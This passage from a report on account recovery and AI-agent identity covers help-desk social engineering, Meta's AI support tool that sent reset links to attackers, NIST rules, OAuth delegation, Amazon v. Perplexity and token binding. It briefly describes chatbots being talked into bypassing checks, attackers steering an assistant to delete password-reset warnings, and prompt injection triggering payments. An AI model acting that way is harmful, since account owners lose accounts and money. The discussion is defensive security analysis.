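Ten other sites refused any access without the original second factor or the recovery method set up in advance, and 13 demanded identity documents or payment records, which the researchers declined to send. Some support teams saw no harm in letting someone into a barely used account, and others saw none in the owner losing it. The accounts were new, free and nearly empty, so the results may not apply to an account holding ten years of mail. Wang and colleagues cite this study as showing that mailbox access alone recovered 52.1%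 of the accounts, but that figure covers every successful recovery. Mailbox access alone recovered 26 of 71, or 37%.

A service can also vary its recovery procedure according to how suspicious a request looks. Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, looked for this practice at five services already known to use such risk checks at sign-in. Google's recovery checks were the most elaborate. On an account with a phone as its second factor, someone who controlled the phone but not the mailbox could register a new email address if they used a browser that Google recognized. Google then notified the owner, who could stop the process, and waited 48 hours before sending a reset link to the new address. It did not offer this option in an unfamiliar browser.

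For the other four services, the researchers signed in to test accounts more than 20 times over about six weeks. They then tried to recover each account once from the usual browser and once through Tor, an anonymity network that services tend to distrust. LinkedIn added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, to the Tor attempt. Amazon sometimes did the same. Dropbox and GOG, a video game store, treated both requests alike.

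A CAPTCHA makes it harder to attack thousands of accounts but hardly slows a person attacking one. Büttner and colleagues therefore rank it just above no check at all, below questions about the account, and well below requiring a second factor set up in advance. To its credit, LinkedIn did not let the same phone number serve as both the second factor and the means of resetting the password, the combination that defeats two-factor sign-in as explained above. However, its error message for this was wrong, and the company indicated that it had no plans to correct it soon.

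Problems can continue after the reset. Rao and Sonkeri examined 22 popular sites and found at least one weakness at every one. Their list of weaknesses is broad enough to include not prompting people to check their activity log, so the result doesn't mean that all 22 were easy to break into. Some are serious, though. When a site leaves existing sessions open after a recovery, the owner may stay signed in and never notice that an attacker has got in too. If both can read the mailbox, they can take turns resetting the password until one changes the recovery settings and locks the other out. The site has no way to distinguish the owner from the attacker.

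### A human help desk

Attackers can also phone a help desk and ask for a password. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the cleaning-products company's suit against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk.

Clorox alleges in a lawsuit that on August 11, 2023 an attacker called the help desk posing as an employee and asked for a new password for Okta, the company's sign-in service. The clerk told the caller to connect to the company network first. When the caller claimed not to have that password either, the clerk reset both. In that call and others that day, the help desk reset the second factor twice, reset the Okta credentials again, and changed the phone number that received the employee's text codes. According to the suit, nobody ever checked who was calling. The attacker used the account to study the network,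 then did the same with the account of an IT security employee, which had much wider access. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million.

Clorox had rules against this. Since January 2023, clerks were supposed to use an identity-checking tool or, if it was unavailable, ask for the name of the employee's manager and the account username. They were also supposed to email the employee and the manager after a reset, but Clorox alleges they sent no emails. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

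These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but Clorox says it has recordings of the calls and has included transcripts in its filing. That is fairly strong evidence of what the clerks did, though not of who should pay for the damage. Following the fallback rule would not have given much protection, because a determined caller can find out a manager's name and a username beforehand. The clerks could also replace the password, the second factor and the phone number, so one persuasive caller could have them all changed, however many factors the sign-in page required.

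### An AI help desk

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5, 2026 to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system did not properly check that the address they gave belonged to the account, so attackers received links for other people's accounts at their own addresses. They could then choose a new password and sign in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor sign-in.

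The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, and lists 20,225 people affected. Meta calls its count an upper bound, since some of those people may have been account owners using the tool legitimately. The victims included the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member, which attackers briefly defaced with pro-Iranian messages, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Instructions for exploiting the tool began to spread on Telegram on May 31, the day Meta says it discovered the problem, but attackers had apparently been exploiting it for six weeks. Meta switched off the tool that day, canceled outstanding reset links and made affected users authenticate again. It notified them on June 19.

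Reports differ on what went wrong. Meta writes that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". Krebs on Security cites Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, who thinks chatbots can be persuaded and tricked in the same ways as human support staff. SecurityWeek reports that attackers got in "simply by asking" and also includes Meta's explanation.

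The evidence fits Meta's explanation better. A clerk who is manipulated is persuaded to break a rule, and nobody has shown that the assistant had a rule about addresses. The attackers seem to have needed only a plain request. Goldin also spoke before Meta published its explanation. Meta plans to compare the address with the account's records before any reset begins, which would work however a request was worded.

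But Meta has an interest in making this look like an ordinary bug, and it does so partly by defining "the tool" narrowly. Meta had connected a chat assistant to a function that could hand over accounts, with no working check between them. If the only check had been in the assistant's instructions, someone might well have persuaded the assistant to skip it, and Goldin would have been right.

Both Meta and Krebs on Security report that two-factor sign-in protected accounts, though how many is unknown. Even a texted code, the weakest form, would probably have been enough, because the assistant could replace a password but not a second factor. The clerks at Cognizant could allegedly replace both.

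### What NIST now requires

The authentication volume of NIST's guidelines treats recovery in detail. Temoshok and colleagues recognize four methods.

| Method | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Code saved in advance | At least 64 random bits; works once; the service keeps only a scrambled (hashed) copy |
| Code sent on request | At least six random digits; expires after 10 minutes by text or voice call, 24 hours by email, 21 days by post within the contiguous US and 30 days elsewhere |
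| Code sent to a trusted contact | As for a code sent on request, with up to 24 extra hours for the contact to pass it on |
| Repeated identity check | As strict as the original check; the result must match the account |

A service must limit the number of wrong guesses at a code. Ten guesses at a six-digit code have a one in 100,000 chance of success, while a single guess of "pizza" for a security question about favorite food succeeds nearly one time in five. A saved code needs to be much longer because it may be kept for years, which gives an attacker far more time to guess it.

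Recovering an account that allows only single-factor sign-in takes one recovery code. An account that supports two-factor sign-in at the middle assurance level, AAL2, requires either two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus an authenticator the person still has (a password counts), or a repeated identity check. The same applies to most AAL3 accounts, but if the provider originally checked the person's identity on site at the highest level, it must compare a new fingerprint or other biometric with the one it collected then.

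NIST also requires services to notify the account holder of every recovery. Services must support at least two notification addresses per account and alert all of them except, in most cases, postal addresses. If the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter. The notice must explain what to do if the recipient did not request the recovery.

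These rules do not bind Meta or Clorox, and they would prevent only some of the failures above. The four methods they allow do not include secret questions. Amft and colleagues could still have used the mailbox to get past a second factor under the two-proof rule, because they also had the password, and a password plus an emailed code satisfies the rule. For accounts with a second factor, the rule does stop a thief who can read the mailbox but has neither the password nor another proof. It would change little for people who use only a password, because the rules still let them recover their accounts with a single emailed code. Most of the sites that Li and colleagues found open to anyone with the mailbox could therefore stay that way and still comply.

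Two different methods can also share one point of failure. If someone emails themselves a photo of a saved code, a thief who breaks into the mailbox can get both that code and any code that arrives by email. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about people who keep backup codes in the same password manager as their passwords.

At Clorox, requiring two proofs would have stopped the calls as the suit describes them. But Clorox already had rules on identity checks and notices, which by its own account the clerks ignored, and they would probably have ignored stricter rules too. The reset software itself would have had to block resets until it received the proofs. Temoshok and colleagues also let a service add other recovery methods, such as talking to a support agent, if it analyzes the risk and documents the decision. That could include a help desk, although the list of acceptable proofs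 for AAL2 accounts has no exception for one.

The main issue in the Instagram case is which addresses may receive a code. Temoshok and colleagues require services to verify any new recovery address by sending a confirmation code to it. That step alone would not have stopped the attackers, who could read their own mail. The rule that only the account holder may add an address would have stopped them, because an address given during a recovery request does not yet belong to the account. Prompt notices to the owners' existing addresses might also have exposed the problem in April, but Meta does not say whether owners received any automatic notice at the time.

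### Lessons for agents

When the employee lets an assistant into the travel account, the list of costs c₁ to cₖ gets longer, because an attacker can now also go through the assistant operator's servers, a token stored on them, or the operator's help desk. What the attacker gains depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If it can see only the calendar, the attacker gets only the calendar. If it can read mail, the attacker can also read reset links, so a weak help desk at the operator could let the attacker get around strong sign-ins at companies the operator has never dealt with.

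Agents have an advantage over people here because they can be replaced. When a person loses a phone, recovery is difficult because the service has to decide whether the person trying to get back into the account is its owner. An agent that has lost its key doesn't need to prove that it is the same agent. The account holder can sign in, cancel the old agent's access and approve a new one with a new key. A service that works this way never needs a procedure for letting an agent back in, so attackers have none to abuse. However, work stops until the account holder is available, and an assistant waiting for a cheaper fare might miss it. A company whose agent runs the payroll may not accept the delay and may want automatic recovery, which should require at least as much proof as the original approval did.

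Agents will also increasingly staff help desks, as Instagram's assistant did. Companies cannot count on a language model, or on every clerk, to resist persuasion. It is safer for the agent to collect a request and pass it to ordinary code that checks it against the account's records and can refuse it. Limiting what any one conversation can change also helps, as it did for the accounts with a second factor. Instagram is a single case, so it cannot show how often AI help desks fail compared with human ones.

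Notices and waiting periods work only if someone reads the mail. If the employee has asked the assistant to archive routine messages, it might archive a password-reset warning too, and Google's 48-hour wait could pass before the employee sees it. An attacker who can steer the assistant could have it delete the warning. Wang and colleagues advise sites not to send alerts through a channel that is also used for signing in, because whoever controls that channel can remove them. For people who use an assistant, alerts should also go somewhere the assistant can't access, such as a phone it does not manage.

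## Impersonation and delegation

An assistant can delete a password-reset warning because the mail host treats the assistant's requests as the employee's own. The host could treat them differently only if the credential the assistant presents distinguished it from the employee.

### What a service can see

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation and delegation between two parties, A and B. When A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within some defined context, and a service receiving A's credential cannot distinguish A from B. When B delegates to A, A keeps a separate identity, and the service treats A as B's representative, using some of B's rights.

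How much access a token grants does not determine whether it is an impersonation token or a delegated one. A token that only allows reading one calendar for an hour is still an impersonation token if it identifies only the employee, and a delegated token can give access to the whole account.

Suppose the assistant moves one of the employee's appointments at eight in the evening. The calendar's log can record this much:

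| What the assistant presents | Whose account | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's password or open browser session | Employee | Employee |
| An ordinary OAuth token | Employee | The application, by its client identifier |
| A token that also names the agent | Employee | This particular agent |

The first row is impersonation, the third is delegation, and the ordinary OAuth token falls between them. It identifies the calling application to the service, but one client identifier often covers every customer's copy of the assistant, so an investigator can't tell which copy moved the appointment. OAuth has never been very precise about whether a client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that members of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes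 internet standards, discussed this ambiguity at a recent meeting.

### Exchanging one token for another

RFC 8693 lets software exchange a token it holds for a new one for a particular service. An AI assistant might hold one token from an employee and another that identifies the assistant itself. It sends both to the employer's authorization server and asks for a token for the employee's calendar.

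| Field | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Yes | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | Yes | A token for the party on whose behalf the request is made, here the employee |
| `subject_token_type` | Yes | The kind of token in the previous field |
| `actor_token` | No | A token for the party that will act, here the assistant |
| `actor_token_type` | Only with an actor token | The kind of token in the previous field |
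| `resource` | No | The web address of the service that the assistant wants to call |
| `audience` | No | That service's name, as the authorization server knows it |
| `scope` | No | The permissions the assistant wants |
| `requested_token_type` | No | The kind of token the assistant wants back |

If a request lists several services and several scopes, the assistant is asking for every scope at every service, so two scopes at three services make six permissions. Jones and colleagues recommend that software request fewer permissions, partly because the server is more likely to refuse a broad request.

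The server's response contains the new token, its type and how to use it, for example as a bearer token. It should also include the token's lifetime. If the granted scope differs from the one requested, the response must include the granted scope. It usually leaves out a refresh token, unless the software needs to keep working after the original credential expires.

The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of named entries called claims. A token for the trip-booking assistant could contain these:

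```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example",
  "sub": "employee@employer.example",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/4417" },
  "scope": "calendar.read calendar.write",
  "nbf": 1790877600,
  "exp": 1790881200
}
```

The employer's server issued the token (`iss`), and only the calendar should accept it (`aud`). The subject (`sub`) is the employee, and the actor (`act`) is the assistant acting for the employee. The last two numbers are the start and end of the token's lifetime, an hour apart, in seconds since the beginning of 1970. If the server had left out the `act` line, the token would be a valid impersonation token, and the calendar could not detect that anything was missing.

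The standard supports both impersonation and delegation. An assistant that sends no actor token can get only an impersonation token. If it does send one, the authorization server still decides whether to name the actor in the token it issues. The employee's token can also include a `may_act` claim naming a party allowed to become the actor, and the server can check this claim before allowing the exchange.

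If the assistant passes part of the job to a second agent, the server can nest one `act` claim inside another. The outermost `act` claim identifies the agent now calling, and the ones inside it identify earlier agents. Jones and colleagues require the calendar service to base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current agent. The earlier agents are listed only as a record, so the service can't refuse a request just because a dubious agent handled it two steps before.

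The standard leaves much to whoever installs it. A server may skip authenticating the software that requests an exchange, but then anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others. Canceling the employee's token does not by itself cancel the assistant's. The `act` claim also has no settled way to mark the actor as an AI agent. In the standard's first example, the actor is an administrator's email address. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an April draft, proposes a consistent format that includes a way to classify actors. Without a consistent format, the travel site may not be able to interpret what the employer's server put in the token.

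### When the employer grants the access

The calendar example works because the calendar accepts tokens from the employer's server. Many workplace applications instead run their own authorization servers and use the employer's identity provider only to sign people in. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) uses this existing trust in the identity provider to let one application act in another for a signed-in employee. Suppose the employer subscribes to a travel-management application.

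1. The employee signs in to the assistant through the employer's identity provider. The assistant receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. The assistant sends the assertion back to the identity provider in a token exchange request and names the travel application as its target.
3. The identity provider checks whether the employer allows this assistant to use the travel application for this employee. If so, it returns a short-lived signed grant.
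4. The assistant presents the grant to the travel application's authorization server. That server already trusts the identity provider, so it checks the signature and issues an access token of its own.

The employer's policy replaces the consent screen where the employee would otherwise approve each connection. The employer can see all the connected applications in one place and refuse any it doesn't want. This suits company data better than personal data, since nobody asks the employee. The method also doesn't work with a public booking site that has no relationship with the employer. The IETF's OAuth working group has taken up the proposal, but the May 2026 version by Parecki and colleagues is still a draft.

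### The case against sharing credentials

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo that draws on industry's answers to NIST's earlier request about agent identity, calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts." Fisher and Galluzzo object mainly to the loss of accountability. Banks and hospitals need records that a person can't plausibly deny. If an agent books a flight with an employee's password, the employee can deny having booked it, and the travel site has no evidence to show whether that is true. South calls the result "a black hole for accountability and forensics" and wants services to log the person and the agent separately.

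Sharing also brings back the problems that Hardt and colleagues describe with passwords, because the account holder can't limit the assistant's access or end it separately. The travel site also can't shut out the assistant without shutting out the employee. Fisher and Galluzzo see the same lack of limits when people install an agent on their computer and let it run under their own user account. They warn that an agent with broad access can delete entire datasets while pursuing its goal, or come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

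All three problems arise because the agent has no credential of its own. Giving it one makes them solvable, but the service still has to record both the person and the agent in its log, offer narrow permissions and provide a way to cancel them. Delegation also wouldn't have stopped the assistant from sending the Rotterdam contract to a stranger, though an investigator could have learned sooner from the log that the assistant sent it.

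### A delegation that the account holder signs

In RFC 8693, the authorization server certifies the delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the account holder sign it as well. The paper argues that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has granted the necessary permissions. The design uses three tokens.

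1. The employee signs in to an identity provider that supports OpenID Connect. The provider issues an ordinary ID token with information about the employee.
2. The employee registers the assistant with the same provider. The assistant's operator could do this automatically when the employee sets it up.
3. The assistant gets an agent ID token with a unique identifier. The token may also describe what the agent can and can't do and how it relates to other AI systems.
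4. The employee issues and signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and should include an expiry time or an address for checking whether the employee has revoked it. It can also describe the agent's goal and limits.
5. The assistant presents the delegation token to a service. The service verifies the signature and checks that the token refers to a valid ID token and a properly issued agent ID token before it grants access.

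South and colleagues give an example of why a service might want a description of the agent. A doctor's text-only agent signs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limitation, it could have requested that a person review the video.

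The employee's signature is better evidence of approval than an entry on a server, because the provider can't simply invent it afterwards. But every account holder would need a signing key and software that clearly shows what they are about to sign. People lose keys, so the scheme would also need a recovery procedure, with the same difficulties that account recovery already has. The scheme helps only at services that accept the tokens.

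### Sites that don't want the agent

Fisher and Galluzzo concede that consumer services are the harder case. A business has little or no control over the identity of its customers' agents, and may be unable to tell an agent from a human if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on authenticators for agents that can be tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing credentials until the secure alternative is easy to use.

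That makes the advice "in all contexts" hard to follow. An employer can require delegation for its own systems, but someone who wants an agent to use a shop that has no way for agents to get access can only share their own access or do the shopping themselves.

Some sites do not want to give agents a route, and an agent that identifies itself is easier to refuse. Flanagan points out that an agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest item never looks at an advertisement, which threatens some business models.

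The best-known dispute concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, a platform may shut out a third party even if users voluntarily gave that party their credentials. If the third party keeps accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter, its access is unauthorized.

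A district court accepted Amazon's argument and temporarily barred Perplexity from letting Comet's users do this. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order, becoming the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges held that Comet's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

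The ruling concerns only "access" under these laws and on these facts, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. An assistant that stores a customer's password and signs in from its operator's servers looks more like Power Ventures than Comet does. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, wonders in a comment on McCarthy's post whether Amazon might now pursue its customers instead. He also recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against a software company whose customers, as he understands it, ran the ticket-buying program themselves.

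Amazon asked the court to restore the ban and lost again on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21 it filed an amended complaint that now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling only lifted a temporary order and sent the case back to the district court, so whether Perplexity broke any law is still undecided.

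At about the same time, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon's store from it. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that shared passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Amazon's complaint about identification is reasonable, but Amazon also wants Muse off its site altogether, and could have blocked it sooner if Muse had identified itself.

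Zhang and Xu (2026) look for a way to resolve this standoff in *Delegation Rights*. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use the account holder's existing privileges. The account holder must be able to revoke the delegation, and the agent can never exceed the account's own permissions. The agent represents the user but does not become an owner of the account. Zhang and Xu then model a user, an agent company and a platform that each invest before bargaining over the proceeds.

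If the platform decides whether agents may enter, it can wait until the agent company has adapted its product to the site and then threaten to shut it out. The company foresees this and invests less. If the user decides, the platform can't make that threat, but part of the harm from a careless agent falls on the platform and other people, so the agent company spends too little on safety. Zhang and Xu's third option is certified delegation. Agents that meet verifiable requirements, such as explicit authorization, an audit trail and limits on how fast they send requests, gain protected access, and the platform may still refuse agents that don't.

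This would give an agent's maker a reason to identify its product. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification loses less value than either simple rule, but the parameters are illustrative, so the results don't show how the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity should end. The results also vary with the setting. Control by the platform does better, for instance, when the main risk is to other people's privacy. Much would depend on who writes the requirements, since a large shop could draft them to suit its own agent.

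### The people behind the agent

An agent's identity can also reveal private information about its user. Flanagan compares a record of someone visiting several airline websites with a record of them telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. None of the companies involved needs all of this information, but a delegation token that describes the agent's goal could give it to them.

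The greater danger is that companies combine their records. The sample token above contains the employee's email address and an agent number. If the assistant shows the same two values at every site, the sites can match their logs. An identity provider run by the employer would be a particularly bad choice for the job-hunting employee.

Accountability doesn't require this much disclosure. A shop can recognize Comet without knowing who is using it, and an agent can sometimes prove that it has permission without revealing who gave it. Jones and colleagues recommend putting only necessary data in tokens and suggest a pseudonym for the person. South points to cryptographic methods that prove a single fact, such as permission to read medical data, without revealing the agent's identity, but says they are still difficult to combine with existing identity standards and regulations. A different pseudonym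 for each site would be simpler, and each site could still tell its own customers apart.

### Who bears the loss

Flanagan asks who is responsible if an agent booking a trip exceeds its budget. Judging by payment law, the account holder will often be responsible, although the rules predate AI agents.

In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorized debit card payments and other electronic transfers from their bank accounts, in the best case to $50. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, goes beyond what the consumer allowed. Regulation Z also sets a $50 limit for credit cards, but the limit applies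 only if the user of the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A cardholder who has given an assistant the card number for bookings has probably given it some authority.

The account holder probably bears the loss when an agent, rather than a relative or co-worker, books the wrong week. If a court treated the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under a different law, then the account holder made the payment. If the court focused on the company operating the agent, the account holder gave that company the credential.

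It is less clear whether Regulation E protects a consumer whose agent makes a payment because of prompt injection. The regulation protects consumers when a criminal obtains their card or code by fraud. But an attacker who plants instructions in an email never obtains the code, because the agent already has it and makes the payment itself. A bank could argue that the consumer had authorized the agent, and the consumer could answer that nobody had authorized the attacker.

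The European Union's 2015 payment services directive requires payers to take reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe. A payer who breaches that duty deliberately or through gross negligence bears the whole loss from an unauthorized payment. Giving a banking password to an assistant could well count as such a breach, but the bank has to prove it. If the bank failed to require a strong two-factor check, the payer generally bears no loss unless they committed fraud. For online payments, that check must be tied to the amount and the recipient, so a customer who approves a payment on a phone has had the chance to see the price.

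For the Rotterdam trip, the employer's card contract may matter more, because Regulation E protects only consumers, and the other rules let banks agree on different terms with some business customers. Account holders can also try to recover their losses from the agent's operator under their contract with it or general liability law. The Ninth Circuit left that question open.

### An agent in the person's own browser

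Comet is a hard case because it works in the customer's own browser and computer. When a customer asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Amazon receives clicks from the customer's usual computer, in a session the customer opened.

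Under the definition in RFC 8693 this is impersonation, because Amazon can't distinguish the assistant from the customer. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't contradict that, because the judges asked who was legally using Amazon's computers, whereas the definition depends on what the service can detect.

Nobody accuses a screen reader of impersonating the blind customer whose browser it operates, because the customer decides what to buy and the screen reader conveys that decision. An agent told to find a good kettle makes the choice itself. The difference is one of degree, since a customer who names the exact kettle leaves the agent little to decide. A rule that every automated helper must identify itself would also apply to screen readers and reveal the customer's disability. Flanagan raises this concern about agents that help disabled people use websites.

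Amazon also can't tell from its log where the model runs. If the whole agent ran on the customer's laptop, the requests would look the same, and there would be no second company to sue or certify.

An agent could sign its requests using the methods described in the next section. Amazon would then see both the customer's session cookie and Perplexity's signature, and could record both parties in its log. But the cookie would still give the agent access to the whole account. Amazon could stop the agent only by rejecting every request with that signature or by ending the customer's own session. To limit or cancel one customer's agent, Amazon would have to issue that agent a separate credential, a form of cooperation it has so far refused.

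Account holders can do part of this themselves. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend running local agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. For the Rotterdam trip, the employee could give the assistant a separate browser profile signed in only to the travel site. The site would still record the assistant's clicks as the employee's, but the assistant could no longer open the mailbox, where the reset links arrive.

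## Proving which agent is acting

When an assistant works under its own identity, the service has to verify that identity, which could mean several things. A mail host might check that the caller is a certain company's travel assistant, that it is a particular employee's copy and not another customer's, that it runs where other programs can't read its key, or that the employee authorized it. Confirming one of these can leave the others unconfirmed.

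| Question | Usual mechanism | What a successful check proves |
|---|---|---|
| Which product? | Client credentials or signed web requests | The caller has a secret or key belonging to the company behind the product |
| Which running copy? | Workload identity | The caller has a short-lived key that an issuer gave to this process |
| In what environment? | Attestation | A chip or platform reported certain facts about the machine or software, and a verifier accepted them |
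| For which person? | A binding to the account holder | The account holder, or an identity provider, linked this agent to this account |

Identifying the language model answers none of these questions. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same model have the same model-level identity even if they behave differently. A model card, in which a developer describes a model, does not cryptographically prove that the deployed model matches the description.

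### The product and its maker

An assistant can prove which product it is when it exchanges an OAuth authorization code for tokens. It either sends a secret string from its registration or signs a short statement with a private key, and the server has the matching public key on file. Signing is safer because the assistant never sends the private key.

Both methods require the operator to keep something secret, which it can do on its own servers. If the assistant runs on customers' laptops and every copy contains the same secret, any customer can extract it. In OAuth, such software is a "public client". Its client identifier is only a name that other programs can also use.

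Most bots that visit a public website have never registered with it. A bot can give its name in a request header, but any program can copy the name. A stronger method uses HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. The bot's operator publishes its public keys at a known address on its own domain, and the bot signs each request with the matching private key. The website can then verify which operator sent the request without any prior agreement. The IETF is working on this method for bots under the name Web Bot Auth.

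The signature identifies the operator but not the customer. It also works best for agents that run on the operator's servers. Comet sends requests from the customer's computer, so Perplexity would have to sign each one remotely or give every installation its own key.

### The running copy

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software such as a process or a container. The paper, written by employees of companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Ping Identity, argues that agents can use the standards that already authenticate workloads to one another.

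The most established of these, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), names each workload with an address such as `spiffe://assistant.example/travel/4417`. Here `assistant.example` is the trust domain, the organization that vouches for the name. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing a more general version that accepts SPIFFE names.

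A name proves nothing until something ties it to a key. In a typical SPIFFE installation, that happens as follows.

1. A copy of the assistant starts on the operator's servers without any password or key.
2. A separate component gathers evidence about the process, such as where it is running and which platform account launched it.
3. An issuer compares this evidence with the operator's rules.
4. If they match, the issuer gives the copy its name, a new key pair and a credential that links the two and soon expires.
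5. Before the credential expires, the copy obtains a new one in the same way.

Nobody has to paste a long-lived secret into a configuration file, where a thief could find it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity.

The copy can present its credential through mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity. On an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server does. This fails if a proxy sits between the agent and the service, because the proxy ends the agent's connection and opens its own, so the service never receives the agent's certificate.

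An agent can sign its messages so that proof of its identity passes through proxies. WIMSE has two formats. One is a short-lived proof token that names the intended recipient and carries a unique identifier. The other uses HTTP Message Signatures to sign the request's method, path and body. Because a signed message is not tied to a particular connection, someone who intercepts it could try to send it again. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to accept each message only for a short time, check that they are the intended recipient and look for repeated identifiers.

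Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for production for establishing identity, but not for deciding what a workload may do. The scheme also depends on the service trusting the issuer. That is easy inside one company, but a public travel site has no obvious reason to trust names issued by `assistant.example`. If an operator gives many identical copies the same name, the name alone can't identify the employee's copy.

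### The environment and the person

Kasselman and colleagues compare attestation to the identity proofing people go through when opening an account. The evidence can be as strong as a measurement by a security chip or as weak as the operator's own word, so a service can conclude little from the word "attested" unless it knows what kind of evidence was used.

In the strongest kind of attestation, a processor sets aside protected memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. It computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier compares this hash with the hash of the expected software. If the two match, the mail host has good evidence that it is dealing with an unmodified copy of the assistant. But many assistants send their text to a model on another company's servers, and the attestation doesn't cover that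 model unless those servers supply evidence too.

None of these checks links the agent to a person. That link has to come from an `act` claim in a delegated token, a delegation that the account holder signs, or a record at the service that ties the agent's key to the account.

### How DPoP defeats a stolen token

An assistant may prove its identity with a hardware key and still receive an ordinary bearer token in return. If someone steals the token, the hardware key doesn't stop the thief from using it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension standardized in 2023, closes this gap by tying the token to a key.

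1. The assistant creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it includes a DPoP proof. This is a small signed message containing the public key.
3. The server checks the signature, then issues an access token that contains a hash of the public key.
4. For each request to the calendar, the assistant signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
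5. The calendar checks the proof's signature and confirms that the key in the proof matches the hash in the token.

A proof for the calendar request might contain the following.

```
header:   "typ": "dpop+jwt"
          "alg": "ES256"
          "jwk": (the assistant's public key)

payload:  "jti": "r7Kq2x"
          "htm": "POST"
          "htu": "https://calendar.example/events"
          "iat": 1790877660
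          "ath": (a hash of the access token)
```

The payload holds a unique number (`jti`), the request's method and address (`htm` and `htu`), the time of signing (`iat`) and a hash of the token (`ath`).

A thief who copies the token from a log file can't use it alone, because the calendar rejects a token that comes without a proof. The thief can sign a proof with a different key, but that key won't match the hash in the token. Putting the assistant's public key in the proof doesn't help, because the thief can't produce the matching signature. A thief who also copies one of the assistant's proofs can use it only for the same method and address, and only for a short time. The calendar can also reject any proof whose `jti` it has already seen.

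The protection works only if the calendar checks the proof, because a service that ignores the hash in the token would accept the token from anyone. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so unlike a signature over the whole message, it can't show whether someone altered the event's details on the way. Malware that can use the assistant's private key can also sign valid proofs. NIST describes DPoP as a way to mitigate many, but not all, cases of token theft.

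### Why an unattended agent can't use a passkey

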